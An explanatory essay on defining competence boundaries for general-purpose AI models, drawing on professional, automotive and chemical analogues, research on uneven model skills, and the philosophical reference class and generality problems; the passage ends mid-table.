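# What a competence boundary means for a general-purpose AI model

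## Limits of competence in narrow systems and in general-purpose models

A competence boundary encloses the requests on which a system succeeds often enough, under stated conditions, for people to rely on it. People first drew such boundaries for professionals, vehicles and scientific models, usually around a job that someone had already defined. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants and software agents, have no single job. The same model translates a lease, debugs a program and answers a question about a rash, so it is much less clear where its boundary would lie.

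### Where the job was fixed

Standard 2.01 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002), "Boundaries of Competence", limits psychologists to the populations and areas for which their education, training, supervised experience, consultation, study or professional experience has prepared them. They must study or train before working with a new population or technique. Where research shows that good service depends on understanding a factor such as a client's language or disability, a psychologist who lacks that understanding must acquire it or refer the client to someone else. If no suitable service exists, however, a psychologist with closely related training may step in while working to gain the missing competence. In an emergency, even a psychologist without the necessary training may help until proper services become available.

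Under this standard, the evidence for competence is a person's preparation, not a success rate. Where a word like "reasonable" leaves room for interpretation, it is read according to the prevailing judgment of psychologists who do similar work. The rule on delegation is a little closer to a test of results. Psychologists may give an assistant only the work they can expect that assistant to do competently, "either independently or with the level of supervision being provided". The same assistant can therefore be competent to do a task under supervision but not alone.

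Engineers of self-driving cars define a system's limits by its operating conditions. J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, defines the "operational design domain" as the operating conditions for which a manufacturer has specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, lists typical contents of the domain, including limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. In the international counterpart of J3016, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the domain belongs to a feature and not to the whole car. One car may have several features, each with its own domain. The standard's examples include a feature that drives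 in heavy traffic on fully access-controlled freeways and one that drives only inside a geo-fenced city centre.

A car also has to detect when it has left its domain. According to researchers at the University of York, a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* gives the example of a motorway system that works only in dry conditions and therefore has to detect rain. If developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough inside the domain, the York researchers advise them to consider restricting the domain further. Much of the method's appeal is that a manufacturer can keep shrinking the domain until the evidence covers it.

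A draft United Nations regulation would require the car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver inside its domain, UN News (2026) reported in June. The regulation is not yet in force. The countries concerned have six months to object, according to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

Chemical regulators have a similar device for computer predictions. A quantitative structure-activity relationship model, or QSAR, predicts a property of a substance, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. The member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development agreed in *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) that five items should accompany such a model: a defined endpoint (the exact property that the model predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain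 of applicability, measures of fit and predictive power, and, if possible, an account of the mechanism. The domain is needed because these models simplify, so their predictions are reliable only for certain types of chemical structure, physical properties and mechanisms of action. Modellers usually take the domain to be the region of chemical space that the training data cover, where the model interpolates between known substances.

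This check also applies to individual cases. Under the EU's chemicals law, a company may use a model's result instead of a test only if the substance falls within the model's applicability domain and other conditions are met, according to REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*. The OECD (2023) later added principles and checklists for assessing individual predictions alongside those for assessing models.

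### A model without a single job

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different downstream systems or applications (consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before their release. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule of thumb from recital 98, under which a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, that is, by predicting parts of the data from other parts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act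 in July 2026, left the definition unchanged.

Competence is therefore part of the legal definition, but Article 3 contains no test for it and does not define "task" or "competently". Point 18 does define an AI system's performance, as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and point 12 defines that purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This works for a product sold for reading mammograms, but it gives very little to measure against when the provider intends a model for almost anything. Burden and colleagues try to fill this gap by measuring cognitive capabilities, and leave the numerical thresholds to others.

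None of the older methods works unchanged for general-purpose models. The psychologists' rule relies on preparation and relatedness, on the basis that someone trained in one area can probably manage a neighbouring one. This is a fair inference for humans because their related skills tend to occur together. A person who can supervise a statistics thesis, for example, can nearly always add up a column of figures. General-purpose models have more uneven skills, so success on a task that looks harder is weaker evidence that they can do an easier one. Restricting a language model to the areas it has "studied" would also exclude very little, because developers train these models on text about nearly every profession.

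An operational design domain assumes a single job, driving, and varies only the conditions. At Level 5, the highest grade of automation, the domain is unlimited, according to the specification *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, but the job is still only driving. A general-purpose model's job changes from one request to the next. Engineers also have terms for road types, rainfall and light that sensors can check, but nobody has an agreed list of the features that make a request in plain language easy or hard.

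Defining the applicability domain requires a known training set, a fixed way of describing each input and a defined endpoint. Most leading developers keep their training data private. Article 53 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, obliges them to publish a summary of that data, but nobody can use it to work out whether a particular request lies close to the training examples. A general-purpose model also has no single endpoint, since it may return a diagnosis, a poem or a working program.

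### A schema for the boundary

It is still possible to state what a competence boundary is without assuming a job. Take a model M, a set of conditions C under which it works, and a threshold t between 0 and 1. The boundary encloses the set

B(M, C, t) = { x : P(M succeeds on x under C) ≥ t }

where x is a request. The definition uses a probability because the output of these models usually varies from run to run. If a model handles a request correctly in 97% of runs, that request lies inside the boundary for t = 0.95 and outside it for t = 0.99.

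A speaker who says "this model is competent at translating contracts" has not yet said anything that a listener could check. For one thing, the claim may concern each contract or contracts in general. The formula takes x to be an instance, meaning one particular request. To apply it to a task, a type of work that groups many instances, one has to average:

P(success on task T) = Σ w(x) · P(success on x)

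where w(x) is the share of the task's requests that take the form x. The average can hide a great deal. Suppose that two models both score 90% on contracts. The first translates every contract correctly nine times out of ten. The second translates nine contracts out of ten correctly every time and the tenth wrongly every time. At t = 0.9 the task lies inside the boundary of both models. Instance by instance, every contract lies inside for the first model, while for the second a tenth of them lies as far outside as a request can. A user would notice the difference on running each contract several times and comparing the results: that would expose many of the first model's errors, and could easily expose none of the second's.

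The speaker must also specify what counts as success. A translation might pass if a bilingual lawyer finds no error that alters an obligation, or only if the client could sign it without edits. Fewer translation tasks fall within the boundary under the stricter test. Similarly, in chemistry, the OECD principles call for a defined endpoint because laboratories can measure nominally the same property using different protocols and under different conditions.

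The boundary also depends on the threshold t, the minimum acceptable chance of translating a contract without a serious error. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model makes a serious error on any given page with probability 0.5%, independently of the other pages. Its chance of translating n pages without a serious error is then 0.995ⁿ. A contract lies inside the boundary if 0.995ⁿ ≥ t, so n can be at most ln t / ln 0.995.

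| Threshold t | Longest contract inside the boundary |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 138 pages |
| 90% | 21 pages |
| 99% | 2 pages |

The model is the same in every row. One person could truthfully report that it handles contracts of well over a hundred pages and another that it handles two. Under these assumptions the 50% line lies about 69 times as far out as the 99% line whatever the error rate per page, since the ratio is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99. Halving the error rate roughly doubles both lengths and leaves the ratio alone. (Real errors cluster, so real ratios will differ, but a higher threshold never lets in more contracts.)

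The right threshold depends on the stakes. If a correct translation has value G to the user, an unnoticed failure does harm L, and the model is correct with probability P, then relying on it is worthwhile when P · G exceeds (1 − P) · L. The break-even threshold is therefore t = L / (G + L), which is 50% when G and L are equal and 99% when L is 99 times G. Two users of the same model can both be right to set different thresholds.

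The conditions C, the last thing to specify, include the wording of the request, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts, and whether anyone checks the output. For agents, which act as well as answer, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole system as a model plus a harness, the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. Two companies that put the same M into different harnesses can get different boundaries, much as the psychologist's assistant is competent under one level of supervision but not another.

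### Competence and performance

In linguistics, "competence" has a different meaning. Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), used it for a speaker's knowledge of a language, and used "performance" for the actual use of that language, which is affected by tiredness, distraction and limited memory. A speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Firestone argued that a machine may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or only because a superficial constraint, such as the format of the input or the permitted answers, keeps it from showing an ability it has. In these terms, the schema's boundary describes performance, since it counts successes under C. A request with a low success rate falls outside B(M, C, t),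 but a better prompt or another tool might bring it inside. The boundary is still adequate for someone deciding whether to rely on a product as it stands, but not for a safety tester who needs to know what a model could do if other people used it differently.

### Doing well, declaring support and recognising limits

People often confuse a model's competence boundary with two other boundaries. One is the declared range of use, which covers the uses a provider says it supports. The other separates the requests that the model answers without declining, warning the user or reporting low confidence from those that it doesn't. Evaluators can find the competence boundary by testing the model, the declared range by reading the provider's documents, and the third boundary by observing how the model responds to requests that are too hard for it. A provider can change the declared range by editing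 a web page, without changing which tasks the model succeeds or fails at.

In the older fields, rules keep these limits aligned. The American Psychological Association forbids its members to make false statements about their competence and expects them to refer clients whom they cannot serve. The York researchers want proof that the car is safe inside its declared conditions and that it detects when those conditions end. With a general-purpose model, the limits can diverge in every direction. A provider might declare that its model can translate contracts in French and German. The model might also translate Portuguese contracts well, which the provider hasn't declared, but get German tenancy terms wrong. It might return fluent nonsense for an Icelandic contract without a warning, and decline a French consent form that it would have translated correctly. The provider could deal with the Portuguese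 and German cases by correcting its documentation, but for the Icelandic contract and the French form it would have to change how the model responds to requests near its limits.

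## How uneven the skills of general-purpose models are

A general-purpose model's limits are hard to guess because its skills are uneven compared with the human pattern of skills. This unevenness is called jaggedness. A jagged model may do badly at something people find easy and well at something they find hard.

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a September 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes an unpredictable boundary between tasks that AI helps people do and tasks of similar apparent difficulty where it makes their work worse.

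### The consultant experiment

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) worked with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group and gave some of them OpenAI's GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, when it was the most capable model available. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the results are now historical. The final version of the study appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026.

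Each consultant first did a practice assignment without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it. About half (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 small tasks such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The other 373 advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. The researchers had tested and adjusted both assignments several times beforehand, until GPT-4 could do the shoe work from simple prompts but would get the brand case wrong without considerable human guidance.

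| Group | Shoe work: quality (1–10) | Shoe work: tasks completed | Brand case: correct answers | Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 4.38 | 82% | 84.5% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 91% | 70.6% | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 with training | 5.86 | 93% | 60.0% | 7.33 |

On the shoe work, graders rated the answers of consultants with GPT-4 about 32% higher, and those consultants reached the last task roughly a quarter sooner. The 2023 working paper put the gain in quality at more than 40%. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that consultants in the lower half on the practice assignment improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%.

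On the brand case, the two AI groups together were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The consultants with training did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups is only weakly significant. The last column is perhaps the most worrying, because graders who did not know the correct answer found the recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive even when they were wrong.

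The experiment shows that one profession can include work on both sides of the frontier, but not how jagged the frontier is. Dell'Acqua and colleagues picked the brand case because GPT-4 failed at it, and they acknowledge that having only one such task is a limitation. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a consultant would run into a similar case in an ordinary week. Their preregistered plan also did not mention a jagged frontier, so the concept is an interpretation of the results rather than a hypothesis they set out to test.

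Their frontier also differs from the competence boundary. A task lies inside the frontier if people do it better with AI than without, so where the frontier falls depends on the people. The consultants without AI solved the brand case 84.5% of the time. If the participants had instead been novices who solved it 40% of the time on their own, the same GPT-4, with the same blind spot, might well have raised their score, and the task would have counted as inside the frontier.

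### Errors on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of several families of language models with how hard people found the same questions. Questions that were easy for people were, on the whole, easy for the models too. But for the larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, the study found no range of easy questions on which either the models made no errors or human supervisors could be relied on to spot them.

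In a later document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures in models that came out too late for the study, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal. A single example refutes the claim that a model never errs on easy questions, but even dozens are little help in estimating how often it errs, which matters more to anyone setting a threshold of 95% or 99%.

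Later research suggests that problems that are hard for people are also hard for models, up to a point. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems that require finding the best explanation for some facts. The share of models that solved a problem correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, after adjusting for prompt length. That is a strong correlation for data of this kind, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained (0.67 squared is about 0.45). People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right.

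The exceptions include puzzles that people fail and models solve, as well as puzzles that people solve and models fail. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a November test on 200 Dutch word puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. The researchers reviewed these puzzles by hand and found no single cause. Aya Expanse 32B, a much weaker model, solved only 46.8% of the puzzles that all three human judgments had got right. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models missed some everyday words, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92% of the time in a spelling puzzle, although people came up with them easily and the words were clearly in the models' vocabulary.

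Other researchers write questions around a tempting wrong answer. One example is walking to a nearby car wash, which sounds sensible but leaves the car behind. Eight models averaged 40% on questions with this kind of trap in *BrainBench* (2026), published in March. In July, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reported results on 500 everyday questions, each with two options and a prompt containing the fact that ruled out the tempting one. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Researchers designed these questions to mislead models, so the results don't show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use.

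They are more useful for seeing whether different models fail in the same places. The four models made 325 errors, spread over 211 questions. Counting one error for each question leaves 114 errors, which can account for at most 114 shared failures, so there were at least 97 questions that only one model got wrong. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared the failures of 12 models and found the greatest overlap among the weaker models with downloadable weights, while Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. Even a single model's weak spots can shift with its settings. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which used questions whose difficulty was known from a nationwide group of exam candidates, found that more computation when answering changed which questions models solved as well as how many. A list of one model's weak spots is therefore of limited help with another model,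 or with the same model on a different setting.

### An index of jaggedness

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to put a number on all this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from a list of tasks and a human baseline for each. For task i, they take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ, which measures how widely people's scores are spread. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model lies above or below the average person:

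zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Next they clip the score at a limit C, for example 3. Anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. Without this step a single superhuman skill, such as multiplying huge numbers, could swamp everything else, and a task that no human can do at all could make the score infinite. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ᵢ across the N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

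J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

The paper's worked example uses two tasks chosen to illustrate the method, the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and the visual reasoning test ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the contest, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z-score was 6.96 / 3.5 = 1.99. On the visual test it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives a z-score of −1.02. With two tasks, the standard deviation of the z-scores is half the distance between them.

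| Model | Mathematics, z | Visual reasoning, z | Mean | Index J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

On these two tasks Gemini 3 Pro was better than its predecessor and also smoother, because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics.

That conclusion depends on the list of tasks. Suppose we add a third task on which both models score −2, two standard deviations below the average person. The index becomes 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the trend reverses and the newer model counts as more jagged, although it is at least as good at every task. If we listed only mathematics, both models would have an index of 0.

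The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues describe the baseline for mathematics as human experts, but they don't use that label for the visual test. Compared with the general public, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

Morris and colleagues offer three frameworks for choosing the tasks. The first uses cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Its ten to twenty headings are few enough to show to users, but nobody has shown that a high score under a heading translates to practical work, and the framework may leave out skills that humans lack. The second uses practical skills, such as coding or writing, which are easier for users to interpret. However, one official list has 232 work activities and another has about 14,000 skills, and any shorter selection is somewhat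 arbitrary. The third, deployed impacts, uses the tasks people already use AI for, which by definition lag behind what models can do and change with the economy. Because the index depends on the tasks chosen, it has no single true value for a model, and comparisons make sense only within one fixed list.

The index also cannot locate a competence boundary. It would be 0 for a model that was equally bad at everything and for one that was equally good at everything. It uses an average for each task, which hides whether the model fails on the same requests every time.

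### How often users meet the gaps

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (January 2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, tried to explain why a model with good average scores can still disappoint its users. He imagined all possible tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI model has the right answer at points scattered at random along the line, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The correct answer varies along the line according to Brownian motion (a type of random walk), so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not.

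For a task x between two known points a and b, the best the model can do is draw a straight line between the two known answers. Its expected squared error is then

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6, so wide gaps are worse throughout.

A user's task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one because wide gaps take up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates it with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

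For randomly scattered points the effect is larger. The gaps have an average length of 1/λ. Now pick a random spot on the line. The next known point ahead is on average 1/λ away, because the points fall independently of one another and of the spot. The same is true of the last known point behind. The gap around the spot therefore has an average length of 2/λ, twice the ordinary average. One can get the same answer by weighting each gap by its length:

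E[X*] = E[X²] / E[X] = (2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ

where X* is the length of the gap that contains the user's task. The expected error is a sixth of this, 1/(3λ), and not the 1/(6λ) one would get from the average gap. If the known points were evenly spaced, there would be no difference at all.

In this model, larger AI systems are no less jagged than smaller ones. Doubling λ halves the average gap, but the gaps a user meets are still twice as long as the average. Gans takes this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores, the results on standard sets of test questions, keep improving. The proportions do stay the same, but the absolute size of the gaps matters more to someone with a fixed tolerance for error. If λ keeps growing, nearly every task will eventually fall within that tolerance.

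Gans also calculates the value of knowing where the gaps are. A user who can't see them should adopt the model only if its average error is tolerable. When the average error is just high enough that this user gains nothing from the model, a user who could see the error for each task, and used the model only where it helped, would still get about a third of the value of a flawless model, by Gans's formula. But users have to learn where a model is reliable by trying it, which is slow when tasks vary in many ways at once.

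The inspection paradox argument is weak where it compares gaps with tasks, because a benchmark samples tasks. If the benchmark's questions were a fair sample of the tasks users bring, they would fall in wide gaps as often as users' tasks do, and its average score would be accurate. The paradox makes a benchmark too optimistic only if the test questions cluster where the model is more capable.

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that an organisation's losses in use exceed those on the benchmark exactly when the tasks it most often gives the system are the ones the system handles worst. Suppose a benchmark is half letters and half contracts, and a model makes errors in 2% of the letters and 10% of the contracts. Its benchmark error rate is 6%. A law firm whose work is nine-tenths contracts will see errors in 9.2% of its documents. A marketing department that sends nine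 letters for every contract will see them in 2.8%, so uneven skill can also work in a user's favour. Gans recommends that providers report results for each category of task, so that organisations can weight them by their own mix of work.

### Jagged compared with what?

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". In their scheme, a model with the same peaks and valleys as people counts as smooth, however deep the valleys are. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a reason to question whether AI's unevenness is odd at all. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of listing and weighting them is arbitrary, so any single scale of general intelligence is an artificial composite.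 Every intelligent system is good at some things and poor at others. People, for example, learn languages easily but can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. AI is "strange" only in relation to human intelligence, which is "familiar" to us, and its strangeness is not a defect.

They conclude from this that a bizarre failure on one task does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it. An excellent result on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has broad abilities either. People who do well on such puzzles may tend to have other skills too, but there is no guarantee that a machine that does well will have them.

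This seems right about the index, since J contains human averages and standard deviations, and different ones would give a different result. It is less convincing as a way to explain away the unevenness. If a model translates one contract correctly in 99% of runs and another in 40%, that difference doesn't depend on how well humans translate. The human comparison enters when someone calls the two contracts equally hard and is therefore surprised by the difference. The model might look less erratic if requests were ordered another way, such as by how much of a given capability each one demands.

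The surprise also has practical consequences, because people tend to judge what a model can do partly by what a person with the same visible skills could do, and they decide what to delegate on that basis. Other strange intelligences, such as octopuses, don't raise this problem because people don't give them work like checking a lease.

### Late 2026

The best models now make fewer simple blunders, and some observers think the remaining gaps are of a different kind. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor and one of the researchers behind the consultant study, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it almost an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He thinks it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks,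 but that its failures are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable did the research, wrote commentaries on 35 major works and built a website, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. Mollick checked the work with help from other AI models and found no major errors. However, the first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable made a childish game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm and word choice of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable noticed none of these problems itself, but it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

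In another test, Fable planned a business that would sell news of upcoming park and water projects to equipment sales representatives. Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He ended the test before the business could launch, so it is unknown whether Fable could have run it.

This is one expert's judgment of a handful of tasks that Mollick chose. The trap questions from earlier in the year don't contradict it, because researchers tested older models with them. But a good literature website doesn't show that Fable would answer those questions correctly.

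If Mollick is right, the competence boundary becomes harder to draw, largely regardless of how often models fail, because it is not always clear what counts as a failure. People can agree on what counts as success for a sum or a brand recommendation before they measure how often a model succeeds. Mollick could not always tell whether a fault in the Auden course came from a weakness of the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. A teacher who had asked for a fifteen-week course with tests might have accepted the first version.

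## Whether a request belongs to one domain

A domain is a group of requests for which a single statement about competence, such as "the model is reliable on medical questions", is supposed to hold. Such a statement helps someone with a particular request only if it is clear which domain the request belongs to, but most requests belong to a great many domains.

### One request, five success rates

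Suppose a parent photographs the label on a bottle of children's paracetamol and asks a general-purpose model, in Portuguese, how much to give a four-year-old. A tester has tried the model on related requests and marked each answer right or wrong. The figures in this example are invented.

| Group of test requests | Tests | Right answers | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |
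| Children's doses | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| Photographed medicine labels | 100 | 81 | 81% |
| Portuguese, any subject | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| Children's doses from a photographed label, in Portuguese | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The parent's request belongs to all five groups, and the success rate for each group is correct. With a success threshold of 90%, the request is inside the competence boundary if we use the rate for medicine or Portuguese, outside it if we use the rate for children's doses or photographed labels, and exactly on it if we use the rate for the combination.

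The last row matches the request most closely, but it rests on only ten tests. A standard 95% confidence interval for nine right answers out of ten (Wilson's method) runs from about 60% to 98%. Results from the larger groups don't narrow this range, because their totals would be consistent with all ten answers being right or all ten being wrong. The combination could also be divided further. The photo may have glare on it, the brand may be Brazilian or European, and the parent may or may not have mentioned the child's weight. Any of these could affect the answer, and a group defined by all of them would contain only this request and have no tests.

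Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem, which is much older than AI. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it as arising when a case belongs to two groups, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. We can measure frequencies in large groups but can't directly measure the probability for one individual, so we can't determine from the data which frequency to use.

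One of their examples, borrowed from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, is a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Ten spectators were boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is grouped with all spectators, the scouts or the Canadians. In fact, he must have paid, because nine scouts and two Canadians paid but only ten people did, so at least one payer was both. If eleven people had paid, the totals would not show whether he was one of them. Overlapping totals are rarely so informative, and in the parent's case they rule out nothing.

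### The generality problem

Philosophers have argued over the same difficulty since the 1980s in connection with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Alvin Goldman set out the standard version in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half.

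The best-known attack on reliabilism comes from Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it.
2. The process behind a particular belief is a chain of events that happens once. Reliability is a tendency, so only a repeatable type of process can have it.
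3. Every such chain of events belongs to an unlimited number of types, which differ widely in reliability.
4. Reliabilism therefore gives no verdict on any belief until someone specifies which type counts.
5. An acceptable rule for picking the type must be principled, must give defensible verdicts, and must not rely on some other standard of justification in disguise.
6. Common sense, science and context all fail to supply such a rule.

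They conclude that reliabilism looks hopeless unless someone has a brand new idea.

Their main example is Smith, who looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. Smith formed this belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and by recognising the look of maple leaves, which is more reliable. Smith also formed it by identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally a poor method, although the obstruction here is a window pane.

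Without a principled rule, we could choose the type after we know the verdict we want. Conee and Feldman compare this to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and then working out what was suitable about each winner. A provider could similarly file a language model's successes under "medicine" and its failures under "blurry photographs".

Everyday categories fail partly because there are too many of them and partly because they are too broad. Someone who glances at a garden can tell that there is a tree but not how many leaves it has. Similarly, "medical questions" is too broad a category because a model might reliably answer whether paracetamol is a painkiller but not how much of it a particular child can take.

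Scientific categories are better, but a single event still fits too many of them. When a pan of water boils at sea level, science can classify the event as water boiling at that pressure, water boiling, or a liquid boiling. Conee and Feldman think that always choosing the most specific description of what caused a belief misclassifies lucky guesses. They imagine Jones, who believes that nine is the magic number for elms. Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and declares the tree an elm. If only elms have leaves with exactly that many notches, this specific process is perfectly reliable, even though the reasoning is nonsense.

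Some philosophers reply that rival theories of justification face the same problem. They may be right, but their reply doesn't help anyone choose a class.

Most of the argument carries over to AI models, with one difference. Smith may use different mental processes for maples and for birds, but a given model runs the same program with the same parameters on every request. Arguably, then, there is only one type of process, which is answering with this model. That would give a single success rate for poems, tax returns and children's medicine, which is no use to the parent. To get a more informative figure, we have to divide the requests into groups, and we again have to choose which groups to use.

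### Letting statistics choose the class

In 2004, James Beebe proposed a rule that seems to remove the choice. The rule first limits the candidates to processes that solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure in the same sort of mind. It then divides them by every feature that changes the success rate. The relevant class is the broadest one within which no other feature changes that rate. For the parent's request, we would separate photographs from typed questions because their success rates differ, and ignore the day of the week because it has no effect.

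Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, show that this rule faces a dilemma. Take any class T that contains both successes and failures, so that its success rate r lies strictly between 0 and 1. Let T⁺ be the successes in T. Then

P(success | T⁺) = 1 ≠ r

so "was a success" is a feature that changes the rate, and the rule tells us to divide T further. The 100 photographed labels, for example, split into 81 requests with a success rate of 100% and 19 with a rate of 0%. A class can pass the test only if it contains nothing but successes or nothing but failures (leaving aside infinite classes with a few exceptions). Either the rule never settles on a class, or it settles on one where "reliable" means no more than "right this time". A true belief that came from wishful thinking would then count as reliably formed.

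Weaker versions of the rule have the same problem. Suppose that a feature counts only if it moves the rate across a threshold such as 90%. The successes in an unreliable class still have a rate of 100%, and the failures in a reliable class still have a rate of 0%, so both kinds of class split as before. Suppose instead that a feature must change the rate by at least some amount k, which is less than 0.5. If the class's rate r is at most 0.5, the rate among its successes differs from r by at least 0.5. If r is higher, the rate among its failures differs from r by more than 0.5, so the class splits in either case.

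A more promising repair, which goes back to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, bans features that one can identify only from the outcome. This blocks the split into successes and failures. Dutant and Olsson object that it still allows other features that have nothing to do with competence. In their example, Smith calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. Smith is usually right near maples, and the ban allows this feature because one can tell whether maples are nearby without checking whether Smith is right.

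A model that answered "5 ml" to every question about a child's dose would be a similar case. It might do very well on medicines that come with a 5 ml spoon, but most people, including me, would not call it competent. Whether that matters depends on what we want the class for. If we want to know whether a belief is justified, the lack of competence is a serious objection. But a parent who only wants to know how likely the answer is to be right has good reason to take the spoon into account, at least while the manufacturer still supplies the same one.

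Dutant and Olsson also show that there may be no single broadest class. Suppose a model fails only when the photo is blurred and the medicine is rare:

| | Common medicine | Rare medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp photo | 100% | 100% |
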